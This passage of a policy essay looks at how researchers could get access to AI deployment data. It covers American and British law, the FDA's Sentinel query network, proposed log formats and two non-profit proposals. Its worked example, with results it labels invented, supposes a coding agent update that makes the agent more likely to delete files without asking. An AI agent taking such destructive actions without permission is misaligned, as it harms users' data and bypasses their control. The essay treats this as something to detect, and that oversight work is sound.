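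American states have focused on the developers of the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires them to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither gives academics a right to deployment data. In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers require online services, through regulations, to give researchers information about online safety. Researchers get no access under it until ministers make those regulations, and the Act was not written for agents used inside businesses.

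Among the rules in these three jurisdictions, Article 40 comes closest to giving academics a right of access to an AI product's records, but it covers only one chatbot, through its search function.

### Queries that travel to the data

Medicine offers a different model, in which researchers send questions to the organisations that hold patients' records, and the records stay there. In 2007 the United States Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, to build a system for monitoring drugs already on sale. The result, the Sentinel System, draws on the records of insurers and health care organisations, which take part under contract and keep their own data.

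Each data holder converts a copy of its records into the same format, the Sentinel Common Data Model. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre writes a program to answer it and sends the program to the holders. They run it on their own computers, check the output and return the results, usually as counts. The centre then combines them.

An early study shows that the method is fast but can give a misleading comparison even when its counts are exact. After doctors reported many cases of serious bleeding in patients taking dabigatran, a new blood thinner, the FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare it with the older drug warfarin. New users of dabigatran did not bleed more often, but the comparison did not fully adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of older patients, which did more to make the groups comparable, found fewer strokes and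 less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more bleeding in the stomach and gut.

### One query about an agent update

A similar network for agents could connect several AI companies, or several organisations that use the same agent and keep its logs. The second would suit business agents, which Article 40 and Anthropic's pilot mostly don't cover. Suppose a university, a company and a hospital use the same coding agent. Its maker releases an update on 1 March, and a researcher suspects that the new version is more likely than the old one to delete files without asking.

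1. The researcher defines the question exactly: which tasks count, what counts as asking, and which dates to compare.
2. A coordinating centre turns the definition into a program and tests it on artificial records.
3. Each organisation inspects the program, then runs it on its own logs for the two weeks before and after the update.
4. Each organisation checks the resulting counts for anything that could identify a person and sends them to the centre.
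5. The centre combines the counts and gives the researcher the result.

The hospital happened to postpone the update, so it can serve as a comparison. The invented results below show the share of tasks involving a deletion in which the agent deleted files without asking.

| Organisation | Update on 1 March | Two weeks before | Two weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Installed | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 100 of 2,000 (5%) |
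| Company | Installed | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| Hospital | Postponed | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |

The rate rose by three percentage points where the update arrived and by one point where it did not. Something other than the update, such as busier users, may explain the rise at the hospital. If it affected all three organisations equally, the update's own effect was

(5.33 − 2.33) − (3 − 2) = 2 percentage points

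where 2.33% and 5.33% are the combined rates at the university and the company. Treating the tasks as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points. That is enough to justify a closer look, but a single hospital is a thin basis for comparison, because it may differ from the other two in ways that have nothing to do with the update.

The design also depends on some customers being able to stay on the old version for a while. If the maker replaced everyone's model every few hours, the network would have no comparison group unless the maker assigned versions at random and told the centre which version each customer had received.

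### A common format

The three organisations could answer the same query only if their logs used the same definitions. Sentinel's format divides medical records into linked tables, and most of these tables have a counterpart in agent data.

| In Sentinel | For agents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment: the dates for which a person's records are complete | The dates for which an organisation logged all of a user's sessions | Telling "nothing happened" apart from "nobody recorded it" |
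| Dispensing: which drug a patient received, and when | Which checkpoint, instructions and memory state were in use, and when | Knowing which version a user met |
| Diagnoses and procedures, in standard codes | Actions and results, in standard codes | Counting the same event everywhere |
| Demographics | Type of user and task | Comparing like with like |

The codes would be the hardest part. Hospitals and insurers record diagnoses and drugs in shared codes partly because payment depends on them. Software makers have no such reason to agree on what counts as a deletion, a refusal or a request for confirmation. One agent may have a tool called "delete", while another removes a file by typing a command. Someone would have to write a translation into the shared codes for each agent and revise it whenever the agent's tools changed.

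Codes alone are not enough for judgments about language. To count misleading answers, for example, every organisation would have to run the same labelling model with the same instructions. Local staff could also read a few hundred conversations and report how often the labels were right. The researchers in Anthropic's pilot had only aggregate access and lacked that check.

Withholding small counts to protect users can also hide rare harms. Suppose 50 organisations each find two cases of a rare harm, and each withholds any count below five. The centre would learn of none of the 100 cases. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, could let the centre compute the total without seeing any organisation's figure. The centre could also add noise to published totals and limit repeated queries about the same people.

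A network of this kind would be better at detecting changes than at explaining them. When the counts suggest a problem, someone still has to read traces. The centre could ask the university's own staff to examine 20 of the deletions, or send a researcher to read them on site.

### Two proposals for AI companies

Two American non-profit organisations have proposed ways to open up AI usage data. In *Grounding AI Policy*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas (2024) argues that lawmakers cannot tell which of AI's possible harms are happening. In one of his examples, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions after research found that leading chatbots often gave false information about voting. Without knowing how many people asked such questions and what they asked, nobody could judge whether the ban prevented more harm than it caused.

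Nicholas recommends that companies make it easy for users to donate their chats, publish statistics on use in sensitive fields such as health and education, and run larger trials of direct access for researchers. He also wants lawmakers to protect researchers who collect chats with users' consent but not the company's, and to let companies test privacy-preserving access without legal penalties.

He takes the objections to direct access seriously. Chats contain things that people never expected to share, and technical protections may not reduce the privacy risk enough to justify access. Companies may fear embarrassment, and a competitor that obtained the logs could use them to copy a product cheaply. Published statistics avoid most of these risks, but a company can choose figures that make it look good.

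Nicholas's proposal excludes information about individual users, to limit the privacy risk, and services sold to businesses, because of their trade secrets. Both decisions were sensible for chatbots in 2024, but they exclude much of what a study of learning agents needs. His list of useful data includes version numbers, refusals and error logs, so researchers could compare versions, but they could not follow a correction from one session to the next.

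The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the social effects of technology, asked for those longitudinal data in August 2026. It wants researchers to be able to follow an anonymised user across sessions, see how memory and tools influence a conversation, and link the records to measures such as loneliness or health. It cites the case of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. According to court filings, he began using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it over several months, a change that no single conversation would reveal. The center advised the family's lawyers and is not neutral, but its argument for long records does not depend on who was to blame.

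The center suggests two routes. AI companies could build a shared system for answering researchers' queries, with Sentinel as one possible template, or users could donate their histories on a much larger scale. The center prefers the companies' data because they cover all users and the latest models, but it admits that companies may refuse and that donors will never fully represent other users. It plans to pursue both routes and is still asking researchers what they need, so its proposal does not yet include a data format, a budget or rules on who may submit queries.

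The resources needed to run a shared system are a serious objection to it. Anthropic found it resource-intensive to serve just three research groups. With a common format, much of the work would come at the start, and each new question should then take less. But agents change faster than medical records, so their data would need to be translated into the format more often. A small company could struggle with this work, which is an argument for a size threshold like the one in European law. However, a threshold based only on the number of users would exempt an agent that a few hundred hospitals rely on.

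The security objection applies more to a central archive of chats, which would be an attractive target for thieves, than to a query network, which creates no such archive. In a query network, though, companies would run other people's programs next to their most sensitive records. Sentinel's data holders inspect and run each program themselves, and AI companies would probably insist on the same. Unlike the FDA, the coordinating centre would have no authority over the companies unless a law gave it some.

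The Center for Humane Technology notes that a company may also hesitate to open its records if its rivals do not. A legal duty would spread the burden and embarrassment more evenly, and researchers would no longer have to worry that an unflattering paper might end their access. Experience with Article 40 suggests that such a duty would need well-staffed regulators and a short, clear application, or researchers might wait as long as they did for Facebook's data.

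### Invited evaluators

Academic access differs from the access AI companies give to evaluators they invite. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and METR had already reviewed records of OpenAI's agents after an incident that July. Invited evaluators may see unreleased models and internal logs that no academic could obtain, and they can start within days of an incident.

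Evaluators admitted by a company work on questions agreed with it, usually about severe dangers, and the company can choose someone else next time. They have little reason to study whether an agent that learns from programmers in one country serves those in another less well, or how a year of use changes the way students write. A company's promise to admit evaluators also doesn't give universities the right to check the evaluators' conclusions against the same records.
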